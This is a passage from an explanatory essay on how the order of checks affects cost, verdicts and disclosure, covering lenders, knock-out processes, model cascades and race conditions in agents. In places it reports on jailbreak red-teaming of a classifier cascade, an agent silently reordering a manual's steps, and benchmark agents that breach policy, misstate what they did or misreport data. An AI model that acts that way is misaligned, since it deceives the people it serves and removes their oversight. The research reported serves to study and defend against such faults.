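| Runs both | neither | each failure is a cause | the two failures together are the cause |
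| Bankruptcy first, then stops | neither | bankruptcy | bankruptcy |
| Income first, then stops | neither | income | income |

If the lender stops at the first failed check, the cause of the refusal under both definitions is the reason Regulation B would require it to give. If the lender runs both checks, the bankruptcy is one of the causes under both definitions. That supports reading the automatic-denial rule as covering the bankruptcy, and a careful lender would name both failures. Regulation B doesn't adopt any of these definitions, so this is an interpretation of the rule and not settled law.

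The result depends on including F. A model with only B, N and R represents a lender that stopped and one that ran both checks in the same way, so low income would count as a cause in either case. Anyone applying the test therefore needs to know which checks ran, and this is a reason to keep the trace.

The applicant wants to know whether fixing the reported fault would change the lender's decision. The "but for" test is the right one for this question, and it shows that fixing one fault alone won't work. When both checks run, Halpern's joint cause consists of the two faults she has to fix. When the lender stops at the first failure, that failure alone is the cause, so knowing the cause doesn't tell her that she has to fix both.

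### A set of possible errors

Another way to handle the double failure is to treat it as the set of its possible errors, as Peyton Jones and colleagues do for failing expressions in their semantics for the programming language Haskell. If both halves of an addition have ordinary values, the result is their sum. Otherwise, the result is the union of the two halves' error sets, and a half with an ordinary value contributes no errors.

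If we treat a failed check as an error, the lender's decision works like the addition. This applicant's set of possible reasons is {bankruptcy} ∪ {income}, which is the same in either order, although the order still determines which reason the lender reports. The program never builds this set when it runs, so it can still save work by stopping at the first failed check.

Because the program reports whichever error it encounters first, two evaluations of the same expression can report different errors. If a program could inspect the error in the middle of an ordinary calculation, an expression might not equal itself. The paper avoids this by letting programs catch errors only in the part of Haskell that handles input and output, where the same command may give different results each time it runs. A refusal letter is output in this sense, so two applicants with identical files could receive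 different letters, and neither letter would be a mistake under this semantics.

If a lending manual let the system give any failed check as the reason for refusing credit, as the refund shop could, the system could even choose the order of its checks at random.

The looser standard suits programmers better than borrowers. A programmer who fixes one error can rerun the program in seconds and see the next, but the applicant in the example may take four years to discover the second failure. If the choice of reason is unpredictable, two people with the same finances could also compare letters and find different reasons, which would be hard to justify to them even if each letter is accurate.

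### Reporting one failure or all of them

If a lender runs every check and reports every failure, the order of the checks no longer affects which reasons the applicant is given, and the applicant can plan for all of them at once. But the lender loses the saving from stopping at the first failure. An income check may require buying data or asking for payslips, so running it after another check has failed can also mean collecting personal information that the decision doesn't need.

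Stopping early saves less if refused applicants come back. Suppose an applicant who fails both checks fixes whatever the refusal letter names and reapplies until the lender approves the loan. A lender that stops at the first failure runs five checks: one on the first application and two on each of the next two. A lender that always runs both checks needs only two applications, so it runs four. Running both also spares the applicant an extra application, which can matter because more inquiries on a credit report can lower a credit score. If refused applicants never return, stopping early simply saves the lender checks.

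A lender can't always report the result of every check. If an applicant names no employer, the lender can't check whether the employer confirms her salary. This is a guarded check, and the lender can only report that it didn't run. Also, if the commentary is right that more than four reasons rarely help, an applicant who fails nine checks would get little from a list of nine reasons. The lender then has to choose the principal ones, so the reasons reported depend on how the lender ranks them instead of on the order of the checks.

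A cheaper compromise is for the lender to run, after the first failure, only those checks that use data it already holds. Another is to name the failure it found and add that it did not go on to check for bankruptcy. Section 1002.9 doesn't require that statement, but it would cost almost nothing and would warn the applicant in the example that asking for a smaller loan might not be enough.

### When the reason gives information away

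A credit applicant is normally asking about herself, so a precise reason helps the person it concerns. Someone at a login page may not own the account they are trying to enter. The page checks whether the account exists and whether the password matches. The password check can run only if the account exists, because otherwise there is no stored password to compare.

Suppose the site reports which check failed. A visitor who types someone else's email address and a made-up password will see "no such user" if that person has no account and "wrong password" if they do. The login fails either way, but the visitor learns whether that person uses the site. Users of a clinic or a dating service may want to keep that private.

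The usual remedy is to show one message for both failures, such as "email or password incorrect". This message doesn't reveal which check failed, whereas a Haskell program reports one particular error from its set. The imprecise standard would not protect the site's users, because any message that depends on the actual failure reveals some information. The single message is slightly worse for honest users, since someone who mistyped their address may waste time trying to remember a password.

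Identical wording may not hide whether an account exists if the site still stops at the first failed check. Many sites deliberately make password comparison slow to hinder guessing. If a site skips that work when there is no account, the refusal comes back sooner, which reveals that the account doesn't exist. The site can do an equivalent amount of work in both cases, but it then loses the time saved by short-circuit evaluation. It also has to give equally uninformative replies on its sign-up and password-reset pages, which can also reveal whether an account exists.

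Lenders have the same problem as the refund desk, because someone who applies in another person's name could learn from the refusal that the person's income is below a certain figure. The lender can't solve this with a vague letter, because Regulation B requires it to give specific reasons. Instead, the lender can run the identity check first and the other checks in any order.

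## Screening requests: how order changes the cost

Stopping at the first failed check saves the cost of the remaining checks, so the amount saved depends on the order. Suppose a company screens requests with two checks. An identity lookup costs 1 cent, and 40% of requests fail it. A fraud review by a large language model costs 50 cents, and 20% of requests fail it. The company approves a request only if it passes both, and a request that fails one check is no more likely to fail the other.

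If the lookup runs first, the company pays 1 cent for every request and 50 cents more for the 60% that pass, so the expected cost is 1 + 0.6 × 50 = 31 cents. If the review runs first, the expected cost is 50 + 0.8 × 1 = 50.8 cents.

| Lookup | Review | Share of requests | Cost in cents, lookup first | Cost in cents, review first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | 48% | 51 | 51 |
| fail | pass | 32% | 1 | 51 |
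| pass | fail | 12% | 51 | 50 |
| fail | fail | 8% | 1 | 50 |

A request that passes both checks costs 51 cents in either order, so the whole saving of 19.8 cents comes from requests that fail at least one check. But a request that fails only the review costs a cent more when the lookup runs first.

### The ratio rule

Suppose check a costs c_a and fails with probability q_a, and check b costs c_b and fails with probability q_b. Running a first costs c_a + (1 − q_a)c_b on average, and running b first costs c_b + (1 − q_b)c_a. The terms c_a and c_b appear in both sums and cancel, so a should go first if q_b × c_a < q_a × c_b. Dividing both sides by q_a × q_b gives c_a/q_a < c_b/q_b.

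The check with the lower ratio of cost to failure probability therefore goes first. This ratio, the average cost of finding one failure, is 1/0.4 = 2.5 cents for the lookup and 50/0.2 = 250 cents for the review.

The same comparison works for two neighbouring checks anywhere in a longer list. Swapping them doesn't affect the earlier checks, and it doesn't affect the later ones because a request reaches those only by passing both neighbours. If a list is not in order of the ratio, some neighbouring pair is out of order, and swapping that pair lowers the expected cost. Repeating this sorts the list, so no other order has a lower expected cost.

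The cheapest check should sometimes run later. Suppose the company adds a 5-cent document check that only 1% of requests fail. Its ratio is 500 cents, so it belongs after the fraud review, even though the review costs ten times as much. For a request that has passed the lookup, running the review first costs an average of 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 54 cents, compared with 54.5 cents if the document check runs first.

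The rule is a standard result in the study of sequential testing, which looks for the least costly way to find out whether a condition holds. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews the field and gives the matching rule for checks joined by "or", where one pass is enough. That rule divides each check's cost by its probability of passing instead.

For some conditions, the best order depends on the results of earlier checks. Suppose a customer must pass any two of three checks. The best first check is one that ranks among the two lowest in both cost per pass and cost per failure, and at least one check always does. If the customer passes it, they need only one more pass, so the "or" rule picks the next check. If they fail it, they must pass both remaining checks, so the "and" rule applies.

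### Knock-out processes

Business process researchers call a check a "knock-out" check if it can end a case by itself. *Towards Automated Performance Optimization of BPMN Business Processes* (2015) compares ordering these checks to ordering the filters in a database query.

*Re-engineering knock-out processes* (van der Aalst, 2001) gives the ratio rule for this field, using working time instead of money and proving the rule the same way, by swapping adjacent checks. Van der Aalst adds that the saving is real only if costs vary with the work or the company can use the freed time elsewhere. A salaried clerk with nothing else to do costs the same in either order, but a company that pays for each call to a language model saves money directly.

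His main example is a hypothetical bank that runs five checks on a mortgage application. The last column below shows the working time divided by the failure rate, after allowing for work that staff must redo because of errors.

| Check | Minutes | Applications that fail | Minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 35 | 10% | 368 |
| Current debts | 30 | 15% | 211 |
| Mortgage history | 20 | 20% | 111 |
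| Value of the house | 15 | 15% | 111 |
| Life insurance | 20 | 20% | 105 |

Life insurance has the lowest ratio, but staff need the mortgage history before they can check the insurance or the house. The order therefore becomes mortgage history, insurance, house, debts, salary. On these figures, this order takes an average of 84 minutes of work per application, compared with 103 minutes for the table's order.

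Van der Aalst also simulated the time from an application's arrival to the decision. This time averaged over three hours in the original design, which began with the salary check and ran some of the other checks in parallel. The average fell to 1.64 hours with the new order and one person doing the debt and salary checks together. The wait fell by more than the work because queues also got shorter, as the team that checks debts and salaries went from being busy 91% of the time to 47%.

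The order of checks also affects applicants who pass all of them, because they wait in the same queue as those who fail. Mediavilla Ponce (2022), in *Discovery of Improvement Opportunities in Knock-out Checks of Business Processes*, measures the time that successful cases spend waiting while staff work on cases that will fail. An applicant who passes costs the bank the same in either order but may get an answer sooner if the bank rejects others earlier.

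Mediavilla Ponce uses event logs, the records that business software keeps of each case, to find the checks, estimate their ratios and suggest a better order. An earlier method that the thesis describes also predicts which check each new case is likely to fail. Compared with a fixed order, this cut unnecessary work by 2.62 percentage points on one of two real logs and made almost no difference on the other. The second log came from a Dutch municipality's environmental permits, where about 66% of cases failed one check and roughly 1% or fewer failed each of the other two, so predictions for individual cases could add little to the averages.

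### Where the rule breaks

The ratio rule assumes that failures are independent. Suppose the company adds a 2-cent address check that 30% of requests fail, but every request that fails it also fails the identity lookup. Its ratio is about 6.7 cents, so the rule puts it between the lookup and the fraud review. Every request that reaches the address check will then pass it, so the company pays for the check on 60% of requests without refusing any of them because of it.

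An agent that stops at the first failure runs each check only on requests that passed the earlier ones, so the failure rates in the company's traces may be wrong for any other order. The traces would show a failure rate of zero for the address check, although 30% of requests would fail it if it ran first.

A natural repair is to recalculate the ratios after each check, using only the requests that have passed so far. This deals with the address check, but it doesn't always find the order that takes the least work. Suppose checks A, B and C each take the same amount of work, and twelve bad requests arrive. B catches six of them and C catches the other six. A catches seven, made up of three that B catches and four that C catches. The repaired rule runs A, then B, then C, and refusing all twelve takes 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 19 checks. Running B and then C takes 6 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 18.

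When checks depend on one another, finding the lowest-cost order is NP-complete even if "and" joins them, Ünlüyurt reports, so no known method does it quickly for every long list. However, one algorithm has an expected cost of at most four times the minimum. *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations* (2026) distinguishes the difficulty that comes from how results combine into a verdict from the difficulty that comes from how they depend on one another. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) allows both to be complicated. It uses the probability of each result given the earlier ones to build a diagram that shows which check to run next after each set of results. For a manual with five checks, a computer can try every order if someone knows those probabilities.

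Some orders are impossible because one check needs another's result. In a credit process that Mediavilla Ponce simulated, the final assessment uses a score that the risk check produces, so the risk check must run before it. Ordering by time per rejection alone would reverse them, since the assessment takes 25 minutes per rejection and the risk check takes 33. The method detected the dependency from the log and kept the risk check ahead of the assessment.

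A guard may also need to run earlier than its own ratio suggests. Suppose looking up an order costs 10 cents and 2% of requests fail because the order doesn't exist, for a ratio of 500 cents. The lookup makes an age check possible, which costs 1 cent and stops half the remaining requests. Together they cost about 11 cents and stop 51% of requests, for a ratio of about 22 cents, so the pair should run before the 50-cent fraud review.

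When checks share set-up work, the cost of each check depends on the order. If two checks need the same credit report, which costs 20 cents to fetch, and each check costs another 2 cents to run, the first check costs 22 cents and the second costs 2. For a check that 10% of applicants fail, the ratio of cost to failure rate is 220 cents before the report is fetched and 20 cents afterwards.

Sometimes it is better to combine two checks into one job, even though this removes the chance to stop between them. If errors are ignored, van der Aalst's condition for combining them is that the percentage of the second check taken up by set-up is higher than the percentage of cases that fail the first. The bank's debt and salary checks meet this condition because set-up, such as reading the file, takes up 30% of the salary check, and only 15% of applicants fail the debt check. For an AI agent, set-up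 might be reading a long application into a language model, which can then judge several conditions in one call.

If delay matters more than cost, the company can run the checks in parallel. If the identity lookup takes 2 seconds and the fraud review takes 10, a request that passes both then takes 10 seconds instead of 12. But every request costs 51 cents unless the company can cancel the review in time. Van der Aalst recommends parallel checks only when different staff do them, the checks take similar amounts of time, few cases fail and there is spare capacity. In his simulation, checking the house alongside debts and salary cut the average time from 1.64 to 1.59 hours, and the team that checks debts and salaries was busy 54% of the time instead of 47%. With 25% more applications, the advantage disappeared.

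### A cheap model before a costly one

AI developers use the same idea in a model cascade, where a model that needs little compute runs before one that needs more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cascade that guards a chatbot against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help from a model that should refuse. A small classifier screens every exchange, and a more accurate one, built from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examines any that the first one flags. The small classifier can have a higher false alarm rate than usual because a flag only sends the exchange to the second stage.

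The first classifier is about a third the size of the second, uses about a third of the compute per exchange, and accounts for about 77% of the cascade's total compute. By these rounded figures, roughly one exchange in ten reaches the second stage, and the cascade uses a little under half the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange.

The developers set the second classifier so that, running alone, it flags 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The cascade refuses an exchange only if both stages flag it, so its refusal rate on the same conversations cannot exceed 0.1%. But the first stage can clear an attack that the second would have caught. People trying to break the cascade took 33 hours on average to find a high-risk vulnerability, less time than it took to find one in the exchange classifier the paper tested earlier.

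The saving comes from harmless exchanges. Either classifier can clear an exchange by itself, so "or" joins the checks for approval. An exchange that both would clear costs a third of a unit if the small classifier goes first and a full unit if the large one does. The order changes the cost even when nothing fails and nobody intervenes.

In other cascades, the order affects the verdict as well as the cost. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) describes systems that keep the cheap model's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise use the expensive one's. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds: a cheap probe settles the clear cases at either end, and a language model classifies those in between. If the expensive model went first, it would decide every case, including those the cheap one gets wrong. Putting the cheap model first therefore sacrifices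 some accuracy to lower the cost, whereas reordering the lookup and the fraud review does not.

A cheap first stage can also waste money. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), putting a cheap model in front of an expensive one saves money only if the share of requests the cheap model settles exceeds its cost divided by the expensive model's cost. A classifier at a third of the cost has to settle more than a third of the traffic, and the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* appears to settle about 90%.

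With three stages, this test can give the wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, the stages cost 1, 2 and 100 units. The first settles only 10% of requests, not the 50% the test requires, but without it those requests would all reach the most expensive model. The cascade costs 12.8 units per request with the first stage and 22 without it.

### A cheaper order that the manual does not mention

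Suppose the company's manual lists the fraud review before the identity lookup and gives no reason. An agent notices the costs and runs the lookup first. This saves about $1,980 over 10,000 requests and changes no verdicts. The manual's author may never have thought about cost, or may have written the list for salaried staff whose time cost the same in either order.

But the saving comes from skipping the fraud review for the 4,000 requests that fail the lookup, and 800 of those would have failed the review too. If the fraud team studies failed reviews to spot organised attacks, the agent has removed many of the team's most useful cases. Those 800 requests will also be refused for a different reason. The agent can't discover any of this by confirming that the verdicts match.

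The work on knock-out processes gives an agent little justification to reorder checks on its own. Van der Aalst starts with a list, supplied by people who know the process, of which checks must come before others. Mediavilla Ponce's tool lets users list forbidden orders because a log may not show every dependency. Both propose a new design for the company to adopt before anyone follows it.

*WONDERBREAD* (2024), a set of tests for AI models on business workflows, also includes improving a procedure as a separate task. In one test, a model ranks several written procedures for the same workflow, and the paper notes that a sequence may be preferable because it is more efficient, more robust or free of undesirable side effects. In another, the model rewrites a poor procedure to match a demonstration, producing a document that a person can read and reject.

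If the manual only lists requirements, the ratio rule is a sensible default. If it numbers the steps, an agent that swaps them without telling the company departs from the manual, even if the company would have welcomed the change. The agent can instead follow the written order and report that it costs 19.8 cents more per request, so the company can decide whether the extra fraud reviews are worth the money.

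## Checks that change the state or go out of date

Swapping the identity lookup and the fraud review changed the cost of screening a request but never the verdict, because neither check altered anything the other read and both results stayed true until the company acted on them. Other checks alter data that later checks read, or return results that soon go out of date. With these checks, the order can change the verdict even for a customer who passes every check in the manual's order.

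### A card check that lowers the balance

Suppose a tool-hire shop runs two checks. The balance check passes if the customer has at least $150 available in the bank. The card check places a $100 hold on the customer's account through their debit card, which sets the money aside without yet taking it, and fails if the bank declines the hold. The Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance gives the example of a hotel that places a $100 hold on an account containing $200. The account balance is still $200, but the available balance may drop to $100.

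A customer with $200 available wants to hire a drill. If the balance check runs first, it finds $200 and passes. The card check then places a $100 hold and passes too, so the shop approves the hire. If the card check runs first, the hold leaves $100 available, so the balance check fails and the shop refuses the hire.

| Available at the start | Balance check first | Card check first |
|---|---|---|
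| $300 | approve, $200 left | approve, $200 left |
| $200 | approve, $100 left | refuse, $100 left |
| $120 | refuse (balance), $120 left | refuse (balance), $20 left |
| $80 | refuse (balance), $80 left | refuse (card), $80 left |

Customers need $150 if the balance check runs first and $250 if the card check does. The order changes the result for anyone with at least $150 but less than $250, a range as wide as the hold. Some businesses test a card with a hold of only $1. The order would then matter only for customers with $150 to $150.99, and a tester would be unlikely to come across one.

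The customer with $120 is refused for the same reason in either order, but if the card check runs first, she has only $20 to spend until the hold lapses. The Nebraska regulator says this typically takes one to seven days.

The swap fails the read/write test because the card check writes the available balance and the balance check reads it. A side effect alone would not cause this problem. If the customer pays by credit card, the hold reduces their available credit but not their bank balance, so the order of the checks doesn't change the verdict. A tester who used only credit cards would wrongly conclude that the order never matters.

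The balance check could instead read the account balance, which the hold doesn't change. But that figure includes money that other holds have already set aside. In an example from Washington Trust's *Preauthorization Holds FAQs*, a petrol station requests an $80 hold on an account containing $120. A shop that relied on the account balance would treat the full $120 as available when the customer could spend only $40.

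The customer with $200 is a counterexample to the claim that order matters only when a check fails or someone alters a result. Nobody alters a result, and if the manual lists the balance check first, every check passes in the manual's order. The balance check does fail in the other order, which someone could use to defend the claim. But then whether every check passes depends on the order, so passing them all in the manual's order doesn't show that a swap would have been safe.

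Which order is right depends on why the shop wants the $150. If $150 is the price of the hire and the final charge will replace the hold, running the card check first counts the same $100 twice. If the shop wants $150 on top of a $100 deposit, running the balance check first is too lenient. A shop that has to run the card check first can compensate by lowering the threshold to $50, because the hold reduces a $150 balance to $50. The same customers then pass as in the original order, although those who are refused may still end up with a hold.

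An agent that runs the card check twice can also change the verdict. If each call places a new hold, a customer who started with $300 has $100 left after the second call and fails the balance check.

### Results that expire

Other people can also change the state between a check and the action that relies on it, so that the action is based on an out-of-date result. Programmers call this error a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

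The order of the checks determines how old each result is when the agent acts. Suppose an online shop checks that an item is in stock, which takes a second, and verifies the customer's identity, which takes five minutes because the customer has to find a PIN. Each minute, there is a 2% chance that somebody else buys the last item. The chance that the item has gone by the time of the sale is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, if the stock check runs first, and about 0.03% if it runs last.

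Both checks pass in either sequence, but in nearly one in ten runs of one sequence, the shop sells an item it no longer has. The other customer's purchase isn't an intervention in the sense used so far, because it changes the stock but not the recorded result, which stays at "pass".

This can conflict with ordering checks by the effort they take. The stock check is quick, so the ratio rule may well put it first, where its result has the most time to go out of date. The shop can run it first to screen out requests for items that are out of stock and again at the end, though this adds a second lookup.

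### How often agents leave a gap

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, presented the first study of these faults in language-model agents. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office environments, and removed those about a different kind of attack and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. For each, they examined the correct sequence of calls and checked whether an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable.

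That figure counts opportunities for a fault. It doesn't show how often the data would change during the gap in ordinary use, or how often an agent would then do something wrong.

They tried three defences:

- **Rewriting the request** to discourage plans that check something and rely on it later. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools.
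- **Monitoring the calls** and stopping the agent before it completes a risky pair. A language model had labelled the pairs in advance from descriptions of the tools. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences among the correct solutions, but only 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- **Fusing two tools** into one, so that the model doesn't stop to think between them. In the messaging environment, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

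With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The paper does not explain why the starting figure is 12% when 55 of 66 plans were vulnerable. The 12% may count only what the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight, and eight is 12% of 66. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs. Either way, the drop from 12% to 8% is a difference of about three runs out of 66.

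*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only two papers on this problem, *Mind the Gap* and *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Atomicity for Agents* tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser, using nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. Unlike *Mind the Gap*, it used pages that actually changed while the agents worked. In one case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has read it.

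All ten agents failed when a value changed or when something with a time limit, such as a one-time password, expired. Three of them handled changes in layout because they identify a button by its place in the page's code, but that doesn't help if the price beside the button has changed. The other seven click at a position on the screen, where something else may have appeared.

Jiang and colleagues then gave one of the agents a monitor that records changes to the page while the agent plans, and cancels the action if there were any. The fault appeared in all 14 cases without the monitor and in none with it, even though each case ran ten times and a single failure would have counted. Instructing the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference.

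The monitor reduced the gap between checking a page and acting on it from roughly 10 seconds of planning to about 0.13 seconds. It could not eliminate the gap, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step. It can also interrupt the agent over harmless changes, such as a new advertisement.

### Data used before the permission check

In these agent faults, the check comes too long before the action, whereas in the Meltdown flaw, which researchers made public in 2018, the check took effect too late.

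Modern processors don't always carry out a program's instructions in the written order. To avoid waiting, they start later instructions as soon as the necessary resources are available, while ensuring that the official results match the written order. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) found in *Meltdown* that certain Intel processors could fetch data that a program had no permission to read, and start computing with it, before the permission check took effect. When the check failed, the processor discarded the results but did not undo the changes that the early work had made to the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Those changes were enough to reveal the protected data.

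The order of fetching the data and checking permission therefore did not affect the official result, but it did affect the final state if that state includes the cache. Unlike in the hire shop's case, the order does harm here only when the check fails, because a program that has permission can safely read the data early. This matters for agents because discarding a result does not undo every change made while producing it. If an agent opens a customer's file, then fails to verify the caller's identity and refuses the request, the file's contents may remain in the agent's log.

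Lipp and colleagues point out that making each fetch wait for its permission check would prevent Meltdown but slow down every fetch, including permitted ones. They thought it more realistic to redesign the hardware so that the address of the data shows whether a program may read it. The check would then need no further lookup and could run first with little delay. For existing computers, they recommended a software change that removes nearly all of the protected memory from the program's address space, so that an early fetch can reach almost none of it. Similarly, an agent's designer can have the software withhold the customer's file until the identity check passes.

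### Checking again or acting in one step

The simplest remedy for an expired result is to check again just before acting. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared this with remedies that leave no gap between the check and the write, using a real database and sixteen kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting somebody a role. In one experiment, another program changed the data at the worst possible moment, between the check and the write. With the repeated check and with no check alike, 45.5% of all trials ended in an unsafe write. Those were all the trials in which the change made the write unsafe.

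When the changes came at random times, the repeated check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, while unguarded writes were unsafe in up to 66%. Checking again may therefore be good enough against accidents, but it is less reliable against someone who can time the change.

The alternative is to combine the check and the action into one step, so that nothing can happen between them. For example, a shop's database can accept "sell this item if it is still in stock" as a single operation. Conditional writes like this produced no unsafe writes in either experiment, as long as the condition covered everything that mattered. They took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 0.30 for a separate check followed by a write.

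The condition can be specific, as in the stock example, or it can require that the record has not changed at all since the agent read it. The database enforces the broader condition by giving the record a new version number after every change. In the experiment with forced changes, a version check blocked 80% of the actions that would still have been safe, while the specific conditions blocked none of them. The software, rather than the language model, should record the version number. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the language model wrote down, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version.

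The explanation an agent gets for a blocked write affects whether it tries again. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in cases where no retry would be safe. The models retried 48.2% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was, though the database would still have to block those retries.

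An indivisible step protects only the data that it covers. In one test, an agent was supposed to delete a file only if no other record referred to it, and those references were in a separate table. The researchers built a search for references into the delete instruction, but it still failed in all 100 trials in which another program was adding a reference at the same moment. The deletions became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock, a marker that makes one wait until the other has finished.

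Permissions held in a separate service raise the same problem. When someone revoked a permission after the agent had checked it but before the write, the write still went through. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) therefore concludes that the service carrying out an action must check the agent's authority at that moment.

### Reserving what the check relied on

Sometimes an action can't immediately follow its check, for instance because a manager has to approve the action first. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a team with a limited budget. Two operations each check the team's spending when it is at 9 credits, and both get permission. Each check is correct for that figure, but when both operations go ahead, spending reaches 11 and breaks the budget rule. A manager's approval can go out of date in the same way if other operations spend the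 money while the request is pending.

One solution is to check the budget again after the approval. Another is to reserve the money at the first check, so that no other operation can spend it. The hire shop's card hold is such a reservation. It stops the customer from spending the $100 elsewhere before the shop collects it, but it also changes the balance, so the card check doesn't commute with the balance check. Protecting a result from other people's changes can therefore make the order of an agent's own checks matter more.

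### Which remedies restore free reordering

Making the checks read-only removes the conflict between them. The hire shop could check only whether the card is active, run the balance check, and place the hold after both have passed. The customer with $200 would then get the same result in either order. But the shop would decide with less information, because an active card doesn't guarantee that the bank will grant the hold.

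| Remedy | Effect of the agent's own hold | Changes by other people | Can the checks run in any order without changing the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check again just before acting | remains, and a repeated card check may add another hold | can still fall in the last gap | no |
| Check and act in one indivisible step | remains if the card check is part of the step | cannot fall between check and action | only if no check in the step writes what another reads |
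| Make checks read-only | gone | can still make a result out of date | only if nothing changes during the run |
| Put read-only checks and the action in one indivisible step | gone | cannot fall between check and action | yes |

Checking again prevents some wrong approvals but doesn't prevent early refusals. Suppose an item is out of stock at 10:00 and a delivery arrives at 10:03. An agent that starts at 10:00 with the stock check refuses the sale immediately, but one that first spends five minutes verifying the customer's identity finds the item in stock and sells it.

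Running checks as one indivisible step prevents other people from changing the state partway through, but one check can still affect the result of another. If the bank ran the hire shop's original card and balance checks as one step, the result for the customer with $200 would still depend on which check came first.

Only the combination in the last row lets the checks run in any order, because every check reads the same data and none changes it. Even then, only the verdict is sure to be unaffected by the order, and a guarded check must still run after its guard.

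An online shop that also needs a card hold usually can't put everything into one step, because the bank controls the hold and the shop controls the stock. The shop has to place the hold, sell the item if it is still in stock, and release the hold if it isn't. *Atomix* (2026) describes software that manages sequences like this for agents. The software delays the effects of tool calls until the whole run is ready to commit. If the run stops early, the software reverses any effects that have already happened, where it can. A confirmation email can't be recalled, so the agent has to send it after the sale has gone through. The agent can run its read-only checks in any order before the hold, as long as the final sale checks the stock again. The hold, the sale and the email have to happen in that order.

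## Customer-service agents scored on the order of their checks

Benchmark designers have to decide whether a customer-service agent loses points for running its checks out of order. If they score only the final state, the refund agent loses no points for its swap. If they compare each run with one correct trace, every swap counts as an error, even one that makes no difference. They can also require a set order for some checks and leave the rest open, but then someone has to decide which orders matter.

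### "And" conditions and "Chain" conditions

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentOrca*, built a benchmark whose manuals state which orders matter. Its later versions are called SOPBench, after the standard operating procedures (SOPs) that companies write for their staff. (Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *SOP-Bench*, present a separate benchmark from Amazon with almost the same name.)

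Each task is a request for one action, such as transferring money or booking a driving test, and the manual lists the conditions the agent must verify first. There may be a single condition, or several joined in one of three ways. "And" means all must hold. To book a driving test, for example, a customer must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. "Or" means one is enough, so customers might identify themselves with either a password or a social security number. "Chain" means all must hold and the agent must verify them in the stated order. Before renewing vehicle insurance, for example, the agent verifies that the customer has a registered vehicle, and then that the vehicle has insurance.

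The checks in that chain are ordered because an agent can't look up the insurance on a vehicle that doesn't exist, so the second is a guarded check. The two driving-test conditions don't depend on each other, so the agent may verify them in either order.

The agent reads the conditions in plain language, while a separate program holds the same conditions as code. Li and colleagues score each run with three tests, and the agent has to pass all of them:

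- **Constraint compliance.** Whenever the agent takes the requested action, the program tests whether the conditions for it hold.
- **Final database.** The agent's database must end in the same state as the program's.
- **Action graph.** A graph has arrows from the required checks to the action. In the trace, the action must come after every check it requires.

The table shows how each test treats four departures from the manual, assuming that the checks only read data.

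| What the agent does | Constraint compliance | Final database | Action graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| swaps two "And" checks | pass | pass | pass |
| swaps two "Chain" checks | pass | pass | fail only if an arrow joins the two checks |
| acts first, then runs a check that passes | pass | pass | fail |
| acts first, then runs a check that fails | fail | fail if the action changed the database | fail |

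The first two tests detect an order only through its consequences, so they miss an agent that acts before checking but happens to get the right result. The action graph detects this error. But Li and colleagues' rule for the graph requires checks to come before the action, so it detects two swapped checks inside a "Chain" only if the graph also has an arrow from the first check to the second.

None of the three tests covers the agent's reply, so when a customer fails two checks, the agent can name either one as the reason without affecting its score.

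The first version had 663 tasks in five domains: banking, motor vehicles, libraries, healthcare and online shopping. The current one has more than 900 test cases in seven domains, with 167 tools. In the first version, the most common errors were routine violations (failures of the action-graph test), followed by wrong decisions about whether to act and then wrong database states. An agent that skips a check fails the graph test in the same way as one that runs it too late, so these results don't show how often agents run checks in the wrong order. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current agents.

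### Successes that break the rules

τ-bench, the older set of simulated customer-service conversations, mainly scores whether the database ends in the correct state. A date-first refund agent would therefore get full marks.

Cao and colleagues, who found violations in many successful τ-bench runs, applied six criteria to each run. Two concern service: whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and whether it answered every question. The other four compare what the agent read, said and did:

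- Did its actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy correctly?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report data accurately?

A success counted only if the run met all six. By that standard, each model completed between 2% and 24% of tasks properly on all four attempts. By the benchmark's own scoring, each completed between 18% and 58% on all four.

Only the first of the four questions could reveal a check done out of order, and it also covers missing checks, unauthorised refunds and every other breach of policy. Cao and colleagues also analysed 131 cases by hand and found a different mix of faults in each model. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, 78% of the violations were actions that broke the policy or false statements about it, while Mistral-Large-3 mostly misreported the policy or the data, but neither category counts out-of-order checks separately.

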